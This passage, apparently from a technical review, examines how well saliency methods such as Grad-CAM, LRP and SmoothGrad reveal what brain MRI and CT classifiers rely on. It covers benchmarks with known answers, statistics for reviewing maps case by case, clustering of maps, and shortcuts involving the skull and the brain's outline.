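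A saliency map describes one set of trained weights. If a hospital retrains a network from the same code, a published map that highlights the hippocampus is only weak evidence about the retrained network, so a reviewer needs maps from the exact network the hospital will use.

### Planting a signal

Neither test shows whether a map marks the right place, which can only be checked if the right place is known. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) chose the place themselves by darkening two small circles in half of a set of two-dimensional brain MRI slices. They trained a network to separate these "lesion" slices from the unaltered ones, and repeated the experiment with the same circles on Perlin noise, a smooth random texture. The networks reached 94% accuracy on the MRI slices and 98% on the noise.

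The maps depended strongly on the background, even though the lesions were identical. Guided backpropagation largely reproduced the background, as expected from its failure in the randomisation test. The plain gradient scored relatively well on both backgrounds, while the basic form of LRP did well on MRI slices and less well on noise. Some of the better methods, including the gradient and basic LRP, also marked lesions in slices that had none, mostly on the MRI background. A reviewer who saw only maps of patients would miss this, so a test set should include scans without the signal.

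The choice of score also matters. Each circle was 10 pixels across, so the lesions covered about 157 of the 26,880 pixels in a slice, or 0.6%. A common score, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen lesion pixel gets more relevance than a randomly chosen background pixel. A map could score 0.95 even if more than 1,300 background pixels outranked a typical lesion pixel. Budding and colleagues found that almost every method scored well on this measure, and they considered precision-based scores more reliable.

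Siegel and colleagues object to planted lesions in general, including those in a 2024 benchmark by Oliveira and colleagues on how pre-training affects explanations of MRI classifiers. They argue that altering a scan turns the task into detecting an artificial pattern, and that a method that finds sharp artificial circles may not find a slightly thinner cortex. They instead leave the scans unaltered and change what the network has to predict.

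### A target that depends on one region

The benchmark by Siegel and colleagues used about 45,000 scans from UK Biobank, a British population study. Its main task was to predict anatomical measurements such as the volume of the left hippocampus or the thickness of a particular fold of cortex. The raw measurements are not useful for testing saliency maps because the sizes of brain structures are correlated. A network can estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the ventricles, and a map that marks the ventricles might then correctly show what the network used.

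To remove the shared part, the researchers collected other measurements from the same people, 99 for subcortical targets and 444 for cortical ones, and excluded everything related to the target structure. Principal component analysis reduced these to a few patterns $p_k$ in which many regions vary together. They then fitted the raw measurement $y$ as a weighted sum of the patterns and kept what was left over:

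$$y = b_0 + \sum_k b_k\,p_k + r$$

The researchers used the residual $r$ as the new target. For the hippocampus, $r$ is roughly how much larger or smaller it is than expected from the rest of the brain. They chose the number of patterns by eye, from images showing which voxels correlated with $r$, and used between 15 (brain stem) and 425 (gyrus rectus, a fold above the eye sockets). Of the voxels that correlated significantly with hippocampal volume, 11% lay in or next to the hippocampus before correction and 90% afterwards.

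They then checked the result by setting the target region to zero in every scan and training new networks. $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, fell from 0.74 to 0.00 for the pallidum, from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate nucleus and from 0.72 to 0.04 for the hippocampus. For the brain stem, it was still 0.31, so that region makes a poor test case.

Three further tasks were closer to medical practice.

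- Two "artificial diseases" each combined two corrected measurements. In one, a person counted as a patient if the gyrus rectus had a large area and the caudate nucleus a small volume. The networks were 83% and 80% accurate. Calling everyone healthy would have scored about 75%, and so would perfect knowledge of just one of the two regions, which suggests that the networks did use both.
- For lesion load, the network predicted the volume of white matter lesions, and an automatic outline of each person's own lesions served as the correct answer. $R^2$ was 0.93.
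- For brain age, the network predicted a person's age. No correct map exists here, so the researchers compared the 17 highest-ranking regions with 17 regions that earlier research links to ageing. This comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

### What Grad-CAM, LRP and SmoothGrad marked

Siegel and colleagues scored the maps in three ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that falls inside the correct region $M$, which they widened by 2 mm for the anatomical targets:

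$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{v \in M} |R_v|}{\sum_v |R_v|}$$

The true positive rate is the share of scans in which the correct region ranked among the top three of 101 regions, ordered by the 99th percentile of relevance within each. A random ranking would succeed about 3% of the time. For the false positive rate, the correct region was widened by 2 cm, and a scan counted as a false positive if relevance outside the widened region exceeded the 99th percentile of relevance inside it. A map that marks both the correct region and a distant one can count towards both rates.

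The table gives the results for eight anatomical targets. Grad-CAM here uses the last convolutional layer, and the LRP column covers four combinations of rules.

| Target | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
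| Caudate nucleus, volume | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

Grad-CAM was unpredictable, finding the caudate nucleus in most scans but the neighbouring putamen in none. It did little better than chance on the hippocampus, the structure that matters most in Alzheimer's research. Using an earlier layer with finer resolution raised the rate at which it found the hippocampus to 0.65 but lowered the rate for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08. Someone studying a real disease could not tell which layer to trust.

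LRP marked distant, unrelated regions in a large share of scans, often in a symmetrical pattern on both sides of the brain that a reader could mistake for a widespread effect of disease. For the thickness of the short insular gyrus, this happened in at least 86% of scans with every combination of rules.

On relevance mass accuracy, SmoothGrad also beat every version of LRP and Grad-CAM by a statistically significant margin. Siegel and colleagues rescaled each row of the coloured charts that summarise these scores to run from the worst method to the best, so the colours show the ranking for each task but not how large the differences were. Gradient times input and DeepLift, which compares each scan with a reference scan, also did well. The researchers prefer SmoothGrad because it needs no baseline.

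### Why LRP might drift to edges

Gradient times input is equivalent to the most basic LRP rule, so its good performance suggests that LRP's problems come from the more elaborate rules. Siegel and colleagues point out that LRP's developers refined those rules on photographs, where a map looks convincing if it traces the outline of an object. They suspect that the rules favour high-contrast boundaries and extreme brightness values, and give less weight to negative contributions, which could matter more when a network predicts a quantity than when it recognises an object.

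The researchers did not test these explanations separately, but their false positive rates give some evidence. For all eight targets, the combinations with the flat first-layer rule, which ignores brightness, had lower rates than their counterparts (0.41 against 0.68 for the hippocampus, for example). This is consistent with brightness amplifying the errors. For five of the eight targets, discarding all negative contributions gave higher rates than keeping some of them, mostly by small amounts. For the other three (the putamen, the orbital gyrus and the gyrus rectus), the result depended on the first-layer rule.

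To test whether photographs are different, the researchers ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs with outlined objects. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad comparatively badly. A method's reputation in ordinary image recognition is therefore a poor guide to its performance on brain scans. The comparison is not exact, though, because an object's outline only approximates what the network used. A network may recognise a boat partly by the water, for example. The researchers also discarded negative relevance for photographs but converted it to positive values for brain scans.

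### Is relevance outside the region always an error?

The case against LRP depends on the claim that the networks used only the target region. The networks could no longer make the prediction when that region was removed, so the region was necessary, but they may also have used other parts of the scan.

Suppose hippocampal volume is $h = g + l$, where $g$ is shared with the rest of the brain, $l$ is purely local, and the two are uncorrelated with equal variance. After correction, the target is $l$. A network that measures only the hippocampus can explain half of the variance in $l$. If it also estimates $g$ from other regions, it can compute $h - g$ and explain all of it. With the hippocampus removed, the network can estimate only $g$, so $R^2$ is zero, even though the other regions double $R^2$ when combined with the hippocampus.

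A suppressor variable is an input that is unrelated to the target but helps cancel noise in another input. Siegel and colleagues concede in their supplement that suppressors could plausibly produce relevance outside the target region. They argue that a method for medical use should prioritize regions directly related to the target. That is a reasonable view of what doctors need, but it is a different criterion from faithfulness, and someone looking for shortcuts wants to see everything the network used.

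Some of LRP's "false positives" could be correct, but it seems unlikely that most of them are. The gyrus rectus target required the most components to correct, yet it had the lowest false positive rate with all four LRP combinations. This is weak evidence, because the number of components doesn't measure how much shared variance they removed. A direct check would be to alter the distant regions that LRP marks and see whether the prediction changes.

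### Opposite accounts of the same ventricles

A further experiment shows why the choice of saliency method matters. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to predict age and applied it to 142 people with multiple sclerosis and to matched healthy controls. Multiple sclerosis often enlarges the ventricles, as ageing does, so the researchers wanted to know whether the network was treating this enlargement as a sign of age.

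According to LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the area around the ventricles raised the predicted age more in patients with multiple sclerosis than in controls. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and gradient times input gave the opposite result. The first three methods would support the conclusion that the network processes the disease as accelerated ageing, and the other three would support the conclusion that it had learned to discount the disease. The methods disagreed in the same way when the researchers retrained the network from a different starting point.

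Siegel and colleagues hold that the two accounts cannot both be true. They could be, at least for SmoothGrad, if the classifier's response to large ventricles is saturated, because the ventricles could then contribute a great deal and still get low relevance. But this explanation is less likely because DeepLift, which measures contributions against a reference scan, gave a similar result to SmoothGrad. Nobody knows which account is correct here, but the benchmark gives reason to prefer the one from SmoothGrad and DeepLift, because LRP and Grad-CAM did badly where the answer was known.

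### What the benchmark leaves open

All the scans in the benchmark were skull-stripped, so it shows that SmoothGrad can find a signal in brain tissue, but not whether it would reveal that a network relied on the skull, the scalp or noise in the surrounding air. None of the targets depended on the edge of the brain mask either. A group worried about such shortcuts could build its own test by slightly brightening the scalp in one class of scans, training a network to separate the classes, and checking which saliency methods highlight the scalp.

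The T1-weighted scans all came from one study and one scanner model. Most results come from one convolutional network, ResNet-50, although DenseNet-121 gave the same pattern. Siegel and colleagues posted the work as a preprint in August 2025. An illustration in the accompanying manuscript contains placeholder numbers, and the manuscript gives the margin removed around each target region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If the correct figure is 20 mm, the removal check shows only that the signal lies within 20 mm of the target. The false positive rate accounts for that margin, but relevance mass accuracy would give lower scores to maps that mark nearby tissue, even though that tissue might matter.

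The benchmark also did not cover transformers, which cut a scan into patches and compute a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. Many of the newer foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks, are transformers. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to transformers by treating the grid of tokens like a convolutional layer. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) does this for brain tumour MRI and scores the maps by how well they match the outline of the tumour, which measures only plausibility. The paper also reports a measurement that is more useful for finding failures, the share of Grad-CAM relevance in the outer 10% of the image, where there should be little to diagnose.

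*Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) found a pattern of this kind. In one transformer, ViT3D, Grad-CAM showed a strong hotspot at one side edge of the image for nearly every type of scan. ViT3D also had the best scores of the five models compared for recognising healthy people, dementia and Parkinson's disease. The paper reports this as a suspected shortcut that the maps cannot confirm. Given Grad-CAM's record on brain scans, the hotspot might also come from the mapping method. Randomising the model's weights would be an easy first check. If the hotspot stayed in place, training could not explain it, and the likely cause would be the architecture or Grad-CAM itself.

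## Reviewing maps case by case

People have to judge the images a saliency method produces, even if the method does well in tests where the answer is known. What these reviewers find depends heavily on which cases they choose and what they know about each case beforehand.

### Choosing the cases

Papers often draw a conclusion about a whole network from maps of a few scans. *BrainFusionNet* (2026) presents twelve Grad-CAM maps from a brain tumour classifier and takes them as confirmation that the classifier relies on anatomy, not artefacts. *Brain Tumor Classification and Segmentation in MR Images* (2026) shows only correctly classified scans and suggests that its network learned tumour patterns instead of relying solely on the background. Neither selection is likely to reveal a fault. A reviewer looking for failures should cover all the following cases.

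| Cases | How to select them | What their maps can show |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Every wrong prediction in the test set | Whether the errors share a cause |
| Confident errors | Errors with a probability above, say, 0.9, reviewed first | A feature strong enough to outweigh the anatomy |
| Borderline cases | Probability near 0.5 | Features that push the score in opposite directions |
| Correct predictions | A random sample | Hidden failures |

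Reviewers should sample correct predictions by patient rather than by scan. In their study of skull stripping, Tinauer and colleagues used 990 scans from 159 patients, about six each. If every patient had contributed equally, 100 scans drawn at random would come from only about 77 patients.

Reviewers also can't pool the groups without weighting them. Suppose a network made 100 errors on 1,000 test scans, and the reviewers look at all the errors and at 100 of the 900 correct predictions. They find relevance on the skull in 30 of the errors and 5 of the correct predictions. That is 17.5% of the maps they saw, but each correct prediction in the sample represents nine in the test set, so the estimate for the whole set is 30 + 45 = 75 scans, or 7.5%. Most of these estimated 75 scans are correct predictions, which a review of errors alone would miss.

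### How much a clean sample proves

If a share $p$ of all maps marks the skull, a random sample of $n$ maps contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at the usual 95% level:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 30 random maps show no relevance on the skull, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. With 100 clean maps, the upper bound falls to about 3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of scans at least once, a reviewer needs 299 maps. With only twelve clean maps, the rate could be as high as 22%. Even that bound doesn't apply to the twelve maps in *BrainFusionNet*, because the paper calls them representative samples and doesn't say they were chosen at random.

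The formula also assumes that the raters notice every mark on the skull. If they notice only 80% of them, the bound for 30 clean maps rises from 9.5% to 11.9%.

### Reading a map without knowing the answer

*TrustNet* (2026) presents saliency maps of six randomly chosen images for a network that detects strokes on head CT. Where the network falsely detected a stroke, the paper interprets relevance on unimportant regions as a sign that the network misclassified normal tissue. Where it correctly found no stroke, the paper describes relevance on non-diagnostic regions as consistent with a normal scan. The paper thus interprets similar maps in opposite ways, apparently because the person reading them knows whether the prediction was right.

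A reviewer can avoid this by working in a fixed order:

1. Look at the scan alone and note any visible disease and any image faults, such as blurring or a badly cut brain mask.
2. Put the map beside the scan, with the label and the prediction still hidden. The map should show absolute values at this stage, because a mostly red or mostly blue map would reveal the prediction.
3. Fill in the form.
4. Reveal the label, the prediction and the signed map, and add a second verdict without changing the first.

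Showing the scan and the map side by side is better than using a coloured overlay, which covers the anatomy the reviewer is trying to identify. The map should also include everything the network received. *A Dual-Branch Frequency-Aware Attention Framework for Rare Neurological Disease Classification* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to check whether a network relies on image borders, background or skull, but it displays the maps on a cropped image, so they can't show reliance on any border that the crop removed.

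The form should offer a closed list of structures that includes the scalp, skull, eyes, air, brain outline and edges of the volume. Raters who can choose only among brain regions may file a mark on the skull under the nearest lobe. The form also needs separate boxes for where the marks are and whether the disease changes that structure, and a "can't tell" option.

### When two raters disagree

Suppose two raters independently label each of 100 maps as either "outside the brain" or not. They agree on 80 maps, and each rater labels 20 "outside the brain". Both must then have given that label to the same 10 maps and withheld it from 70. On the remaining 20, each rater alone gave the label to 10.

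| | Rater B: outside | Rater B: inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: outside** | 10 | 10 |
| **Rater A: inside** | 10 | 70 |

An agreement of 80% sounds good, but two raters who assigned these verdicts at random would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of maps. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the most it could:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

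Thirty maps were placed outside the brain by at least one rater, but the raters agreed on only 10 of those. The rate of suspicious maps therefore ranges from 10%, if the raters must agree, to 30%, if one rater's judgment is enough.

For comparison, *Diagnostic accuracy and reliability of susceptibility map-weighted imaging* reports how well four radiologists agreed when reading brain MRI from patients with unclear parkinsonian symptoms. Kappa for pairs of radiologists ranged from 0.42 to 0.74. When three of them read 50 scans again, they changed between 2% and 19% of their assessments. Some disagreement is normal even in diagnosis, which radiologists train for, but 0.375 is below the lowest of these kappas. A review can measure its raters' consistency in the same way, by including some maps twice without telling the raters.

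Kappa also depends on how common the finding is. If each rater had classified 50 maps as "outside the brain" and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.6. A report should therefore include the four counts along with kappa.

### A review of haemorrhage maps

One of the more detailed published reviews concerns bleeding inside the skull. Burduja and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification*, trained a convolutional network on single head CT slices. It had six outputs, one for each of five types of bleed and one for a bleed of any type. On 100 scans set aside to compare it with three doctors, the network was 98% accurate at detecting any bleed, and the doctors were 81%, 95% and 96% accurate.

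The team then examined Grad-CAM maps for the scans on which either the network or one of the doctors had given at least one wrong label. The network had given 40 wrong labels and the doctor 39, with 22 in common. Because of this overlap, the researchers suspected the reference labels. The doctors reassessed them and found that at least 25 of the 600 were wrong and another 5 were disputable. A strange "error" with a sensible map may therefore be a correct prediction with a wrong reference label.

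The selection consisted of 35 difficult or disputed scans with 414 slices in total. For each slice, the doctors judged a map for every positive label the network had assigned.

| Verdict | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Covers most of the bleed and no other region | 54% |
| Partially correct | Covers some bleeding, but also marks other regions or misses another bleed | 19% |
| Incorrect | The bleed lies completely outside the marked area | 27% |

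The shares correspond to roughly 224, 78 and 112 maps out of 414. The paper gives 414 as the number of both slices and maps, which is puzzling because a slice with a bleed would normally be positive for both its type and "any". The maps are also far from independent, since there were about twelve slices per scan and neighbouring slices often show the same bleed.

Burduja and colleagues considered 27% too low to be a serious concern, given how difficult the cases were. They may be right, but they can't know how much the difficulty contributed without maps from ordinary scans for comparison. The review covered only positive outputs, so it had no maps for bleeds the network missed. The doctors also reached their verdicts as a team, so we don't know how much they would have agreed independently.

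The typical patterns are more informative than the percentages. On slices with subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain), the network tended to mark the eye sockets, sinuses or nasal cavities. These structures appear on low slices, where blood from a burst aneurysm often collects, so the network may have learned to recognise the height of the slice. Yet the doctors also listed subarachnoid haemorrhage among the types with the most correct maps. A breakdown of the verdicts by type might have explained this contradiction.

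Some of the incorrect maps marked blood outside the skull. The doctors thought this was not entirely bad, since the network had at least detected blood. But a blow to the head can cause both a bruised scalp and a bleed in the brain, so a network can use scalp blood as a shortcut for identifying brain bleeds. One map in the paper appears to show this. The slice had no injury inside the skull, but the network labelled it positive, and the map mostly marked the area outside the skull.

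Grad-CAM maps are coarse, which complicates these verdicts. This network's last convolutional layer has a grid of only 8 × 8 cells, so on a slice 25 cm wide, each cell is about 3 cm wide. The doctors noticed that even good maps did not line up perfectly with the bleeding. When a map seems to mark the scalp, the network may have used a thin bleed just beneath the bone.

### What the raters expected and what the network needed

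The worst maps were typically those for the "any" output. The doctors expected them to show every bleed on the slice, but one was enough for the network to give the right answer. Suppose one obvious bleed produces a score of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.982. If a second bleed doubled the score, the probability would rise to 0.9997, and the training loss for that slice would fall from 0.018 to 0.0003. Training therefore does very little to make the network use the second bleed.

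A map that marks only one of two bleeds may thus be a faithful map of a network that works as intended. The doctors rated such maps "partially correct". They gave the same rating to maps that marked a bleed together with something irrelevant, which could be a sign of a shortcut. All five partially correct maps shown in the paper are of the first, harmless kind, but it isn't known how the full 19% divides between the two.

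Asking whether the map marks at least one bleed, and separately whether it marks anything else, would have distinguished the cases. The doctors' solution was to look at the maps for all detected types together. That works if the bleeds are different types, but in one of the printed examples both bleeds were subdural (between the brain and its outer membrane) and the map marked only one. One could test whether the network can detect the other by covering the marked bleed and running the slice again.

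### Newer reader studies

Most recent studies that involve doctors assess whether the maps are helpful. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* (2025), a systematic review, found very few articles that included feedback from medical experts. In one, two neurosurgeons said in structured interviews that Grad-CAM was valuable for making a network more transparent. In another, ten doctors each went through 120 MRI images from a brain tumour classifier and coloured in the tumours by hand, to judge whether the maps were meaningful. Drawing is a good way to record what a doctor expects, if the doctor draws before seeing the map.

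*A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) describes a pilot study with five specialists, who saw Grad-CAM maps, a ranking of clinical features, or both plus a written explanation. They answered questions about interpretability, confidence and satisfaction. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (2025) also collected clinicians' feedback on explanations that included groups of similar patients and written reports of affected regions.

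These studies can guide the design of a clinical display, but a doctor can be satisfied with a map that misrepresents how the network works. A study of failure detection would show readers a mix of maps from a network with a known shortcut and maps from a sound one, and count how often they told the two kinds apart.

### Relevance outside the brain

Reviewers can supplement their verdicts by measuring the share of relevance that falls outside the brain. *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* (2026) calculated this share for its dementia classifiers and also inspected the maps by eye. It found that the most salient points were largely inside the brain mask.

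A region's share of a map's relevance is hard to interpret without knowing the region's size. Suppose 42% of the relevance and 60% of the voxels lie outside the brain. Dividing the share of relevance by the share of voxels gives 0.42/0.60 = 0.70 outside the brain and 0.58/0.40 = 1.45 inside, so the average brain voxel has about twice as much relevance as the average voxel outside.

But most of the volume outside the brain is air, and this can reverse the conclusion. Suppose air fills 40% of the scan and gets no relevance because its voxels are close to zero, as happens with gradient times input and with most LRP rules. All of the 42% of relevance outside the brain must then lie in the scalp, skull, face and neck, which fill the remaining 20% of the scan. Their ratio is 0.42/0.20 = 2.1, above the brain's 1.45. A separate ratio for each structure is therefore better than one for everything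 outside the brain. On skull-stripped scans whose black voxels enter the network as zeros, these methods assign no relevance outside the brain, whatever the network does.

### Averaging maps

Researchers often register the maps of many people to a template and average them voxel by voxel. Noise that differs between people cancels out, so the average can show a faint mark that recurs in the same place. If the mark has a relevance of 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the mark is invisible in a single map. In an average of 400 maps, the noise falls to 0.05, half the strength of the mark. Averaging is therefore useful for finding weak shortcuts that affect everyone.

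Averaging maps is bad at finding strong failures that affect only a few people. If 95 of 100 maps give the hippocampus a relevance of 1 and the other five give an equally large patch of scalp a relevance of 1, the averages are 0.95 and 0.05. Tinauer and colleagues displayed only the voxels with the highest average relevance, which together made up 40% of the total. That threshold is a reasonable way to summarise a network's main strategy, but in this example it would remove the scalp and leave only the hippocampus.

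An average saliency map can differ from every individual map that went into it. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a ship classifier that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, so the average of its maps marks the centre of the image. Maps of the brain also vary between people. Böhle and colleagues searched their test set for the two most dissimilar maps among patients whom the network had classified as having Alzheimer's disease with a score above 90%, and found that rather different areas had contributed to the two decisions. Looking for such pairs is an easy way to find differences that are lost in an average.

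The choice of maps to average can also hide useful information. *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* averaged the maps for true and false positives together, so the result can't show whether the false positives had a separate cause. Tinauer and colleagues trained each configuration up to 30 times and averaged the maps from the run with the best validation accuracy. Retrained networks can use different regions, so this average describes only the selected network, not the design in general.

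### Clustering maps

Clustering puts similar maps together, so a reviewer can inspect a few groups instead of hundreds of cases. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced the idea as spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). They compute an LRP map for every image, shrink the maps to the same small size, and group them by spectral clustering.

Spectral clustering starts from a table $W$ in which $W_{ij}$ is the similarity of maps $i$ and $j$. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $W$, one common version computes the eigenvalues of

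$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,W\,D^{-1/2}$$

If the maps form $k$ groups with no similarity between groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero. If the groups are slightly similar to each other, the first $k$ eigenvalues are small and are followed by a jump, called the eigengap. For example, four maps in two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs, have eigenvalues of 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83 when each map's similarity to itself is left out. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

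For the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, the method found four groups of pictures. The maps in one group marked the horse and rider, and those in another marked hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The maps in the other two groups marked the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. There can therefore be more groups than strategies, because a shortcut that appears in two places can form two groups.

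The best argument for clustering is that it found a fault people had overlooked. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected a second network's maps by hand for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong with aeroplanes. The eigenvalues for that class showed large gaps, and one group of maps highlighted the padding at the pictures' edges. This padding had been added to make the pictures square, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Changing it strongly affected the network's output. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026) describes programs for computing, clustering and browsing maps in this way, and repeats the horse analysis with them.

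Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, applied the method to 226 scans from patients and 226 from controls. The scans were R2\* maps, which measure how quickly the MRI signal decays and reflect the iron content of grey matter. A network given the whole head reached 64.2% accuracy, and one given skull-stripped scans reached 77.0%. A third, given the whole head but also penalised during training for relevance outside the brain, reached 75.9%.

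They clustered the saliency maps twice, once in each person's own anatomy and once after warping them to a template. For the skull-stripped network, the groups in the original anatomy seemed to reflect the brain mask and brain volume. Those groups merged after warping, which gives every brain nearly the same outline and so removes the differences in size and position that had separated them. A reviewer who clusters only warped maps, or averages them, could miss that a network relies on the brain's outline.

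Only the third network's warped maps formed groups that matched the diagnosis. One group contained only patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain. Another contained mostly controls and had equal relevance on both sides, and a third was mixed. Tinauer and colleagues suggest that penalising relevance outside the brain helped the network capture more biologically meaningful patterns. The match with the diagnosis is weak evidence for that, because a shortcut that differs between patients and controls would produce the same match. Repeat scans could also contribute to the grouping, since two maps of the same person tend to be alike and the patients had about two scans each, while the controls had about one. Reviewers should therefore count the people in each group as well as the scans.

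Clustering can also organise the review of errors. In the supplement to their skull-stripping study, Tinauer and colleagues clustered false positives and false negatives separately. For the network trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans, the false positives split into two groups, one with distinct relevance in the temporal lobe and the other with more pronounced ventricles. A reviewer then has two possible explanations for the false positives and a handful of cases to examine for each.

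Clustering can miss a shortcut that is very rare or universal. A fault in two or three scans is too rare to form its own group. If the network uses the same shortcut for every scan, the maps form one uniform group, with no eigengap to reveal it. Shrinking the maps can erase thin structures, and errors in the mapping method can form groups just as real strategies can.

Adding more information to the maps doesn't necessarily help. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection* combined the relevance of each region with its thickness and volume, and obtained groups that matched the diagnosis better. But thickness and volume differ between patients and healthy people regardless of what the network does, so we can learn little about the network from the better match. For finding shortcuts, it makes more sense to cluster the maps alone and then compare the groups with what is known about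 the scans. A group that comes almost entirely from one hospital or scanner is worth checking even if its average map looks reasonable.

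## When the map points to the skull or the brain's outline

*A Low-Cost Three-Dimensional DenseNet Neural Network for Alzheimer's Disease Early Discovery* used a three-dimensional DenseNet-121 to sort 5,370 ADNI scans into five stages, from cognitively normal through three grades of mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease. The scans still included the skull, and the saliency maps sometimes marked skull bone or the space outside the head. The network was right about 86% of the time, but it applied the label "Alzheimer's" far too often. In a typical test set, it found 99% of the roughly 180 scans of Alzheimer's patients but gave the same label to more than 120 other scans, so only 59% of its Alzheimer's labels were correct. The paper suggests that the skull acts as background noise and causes some of the errors, and it proposes masking the skull out.

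The maps are weak evidence for that explanation. They came from guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues and tends to trace edges. The skull is a dark band between bright scalp and brain, so it has strong edges whatever the network does. The Grad-CAM part is also coarse. A DenseNet-121 usually halves the grid's resolution five times. If this one did too, and the maps came from its last layer, each cell was about 6 cm wide and could easily reach from the brain to the air outside the head.

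The pattern of errors doesn't fit the explanation well either. The network gave more false Alzheimer's labels at later stages of disease, including to many scans from people with late mild cognitive impairment. The brain shrinks gradually over these stages but the skull doesn't, so it seems more likely that the network measures atrophy and sets the cutoff for Alzheimer's in the wrong place.

More worryingly, such a network might use the skull to recognise people it was trained on, because an adult's skull hardly changes between visits. The researchers assigned 75% of the scans to training at random and don't mention keeping each person's scans together.

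The paper didn't test whether masking the skull would help, but a group at the Medical University of Graz did. When they masked it, the relevance moved to the edge of the brain.

### From the scalp to the brain's edge

Tinauer and colleagues (2022) used 264 scans from 128 patients and 378 scans from 290 controls. All the scans came from one scanner running one protocol, so differences between scanners can't explain the results. The researchers trained the same small network on whole heads and on skull-stripped brains, each with three kinds of registration. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

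| Input | No registration | Rigid registration | Nonlinear registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.3% | 74.3% | 77.6% |
| Skull-stripped | 77.7% | 79.5% | 82.1% |

The paper calls the middle column linear registration, but the program could only shift and rotate each head, not resize it.

Skull stripping moved the strongest relevance from the scalp and skull to the cortex and the boundary between brain and fluid, while the kind of registration made little difference to the maps. (The study also trained a network with a penalty for relevance outside the brain, which is a way of correcting the model.)

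The study had no separate test set. The researchers divided the scans into five parts, trained on four and measured accuracy on the fifth, but they also used the fifth part to choose the best version of each network. This probably makes all the accuracies in the table somewhat too high. The comparison between the rows is less affected because both had the same advantage, and the group later found the same ranking on ADNI scans with separate test sets.

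The scalp was at best a poor shortcut. A shortcut raises the score on data from the same source, but the network that received unregistered whole-head scans had the lowest score of all and found only 55.6% of the patients.

The relevance was also thinly spread. In whole-head maps, the most relevant 10% of voxels held about 20% of the relevance, compared with 10% if it were spread evenly. After skull stripping, the top 10% held about 35%. The published averages show only the voxels that make up the top half of the relevance, so they don't show how much lay elsewhere in the head.

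The scalp can receive relevance without being a shortcut in at least three ways.

- The maps used the $z^+$ rule of LRP, which may exaggerate structures as bright as scalp fat. The researchers didn't correct the bias field, so any uneven brightness remained in the scans.
- They scaled the scans by dividing every voxel by 450. This leaves differences in overall brightness between scans, and a network could use the scalp as a reference to cancel them. The scalp would then be a suppressor variable.
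- The skull shows how large the brain used to be. A brain of 1,050 ml fills 81% of a 1,300 ml skull but only 70% of a 1,500 ml one. The first person may simply have a small head, while the second has probably lost tissue. A network that receives heads at their original size needs the skull to tell these cases apart.

Using the skull for scale would be sound medical reasoning, and the map would still look alarming.

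### Reducing the brain to a silhouette

A map that highlights the brain's edge doesn't show which feature there the network uses. It could be thinner cortex, weaker contrast between grey and white matter, or a difference in the outline's shape. In their 2025 study of skull stripping, Tinauer and colleagues tried to separate shape from contrast by changing the input.

They took 990 scans from patients and 990 from controls in ADNI, matched for age and sex, and registered all of them nonlinearly to a template. They then made black-and-white versions. With $w$ as the typical brightness of white matter in a scan and $t$ as a threshold, each voxel became

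$$b_v = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_v > t\,w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Grey and white matter both turn white, so a network can no longer compare their brightness. Only the shape of the area above the threshold remains. At the lowest threshold, 13.75%, nearly everything inside the brain mask is white, so the image is close to a solid silhouette. According to their saliency maps, the networks began to use the ventricles at 27.5% and the hippocampal area as well at 41.25%.

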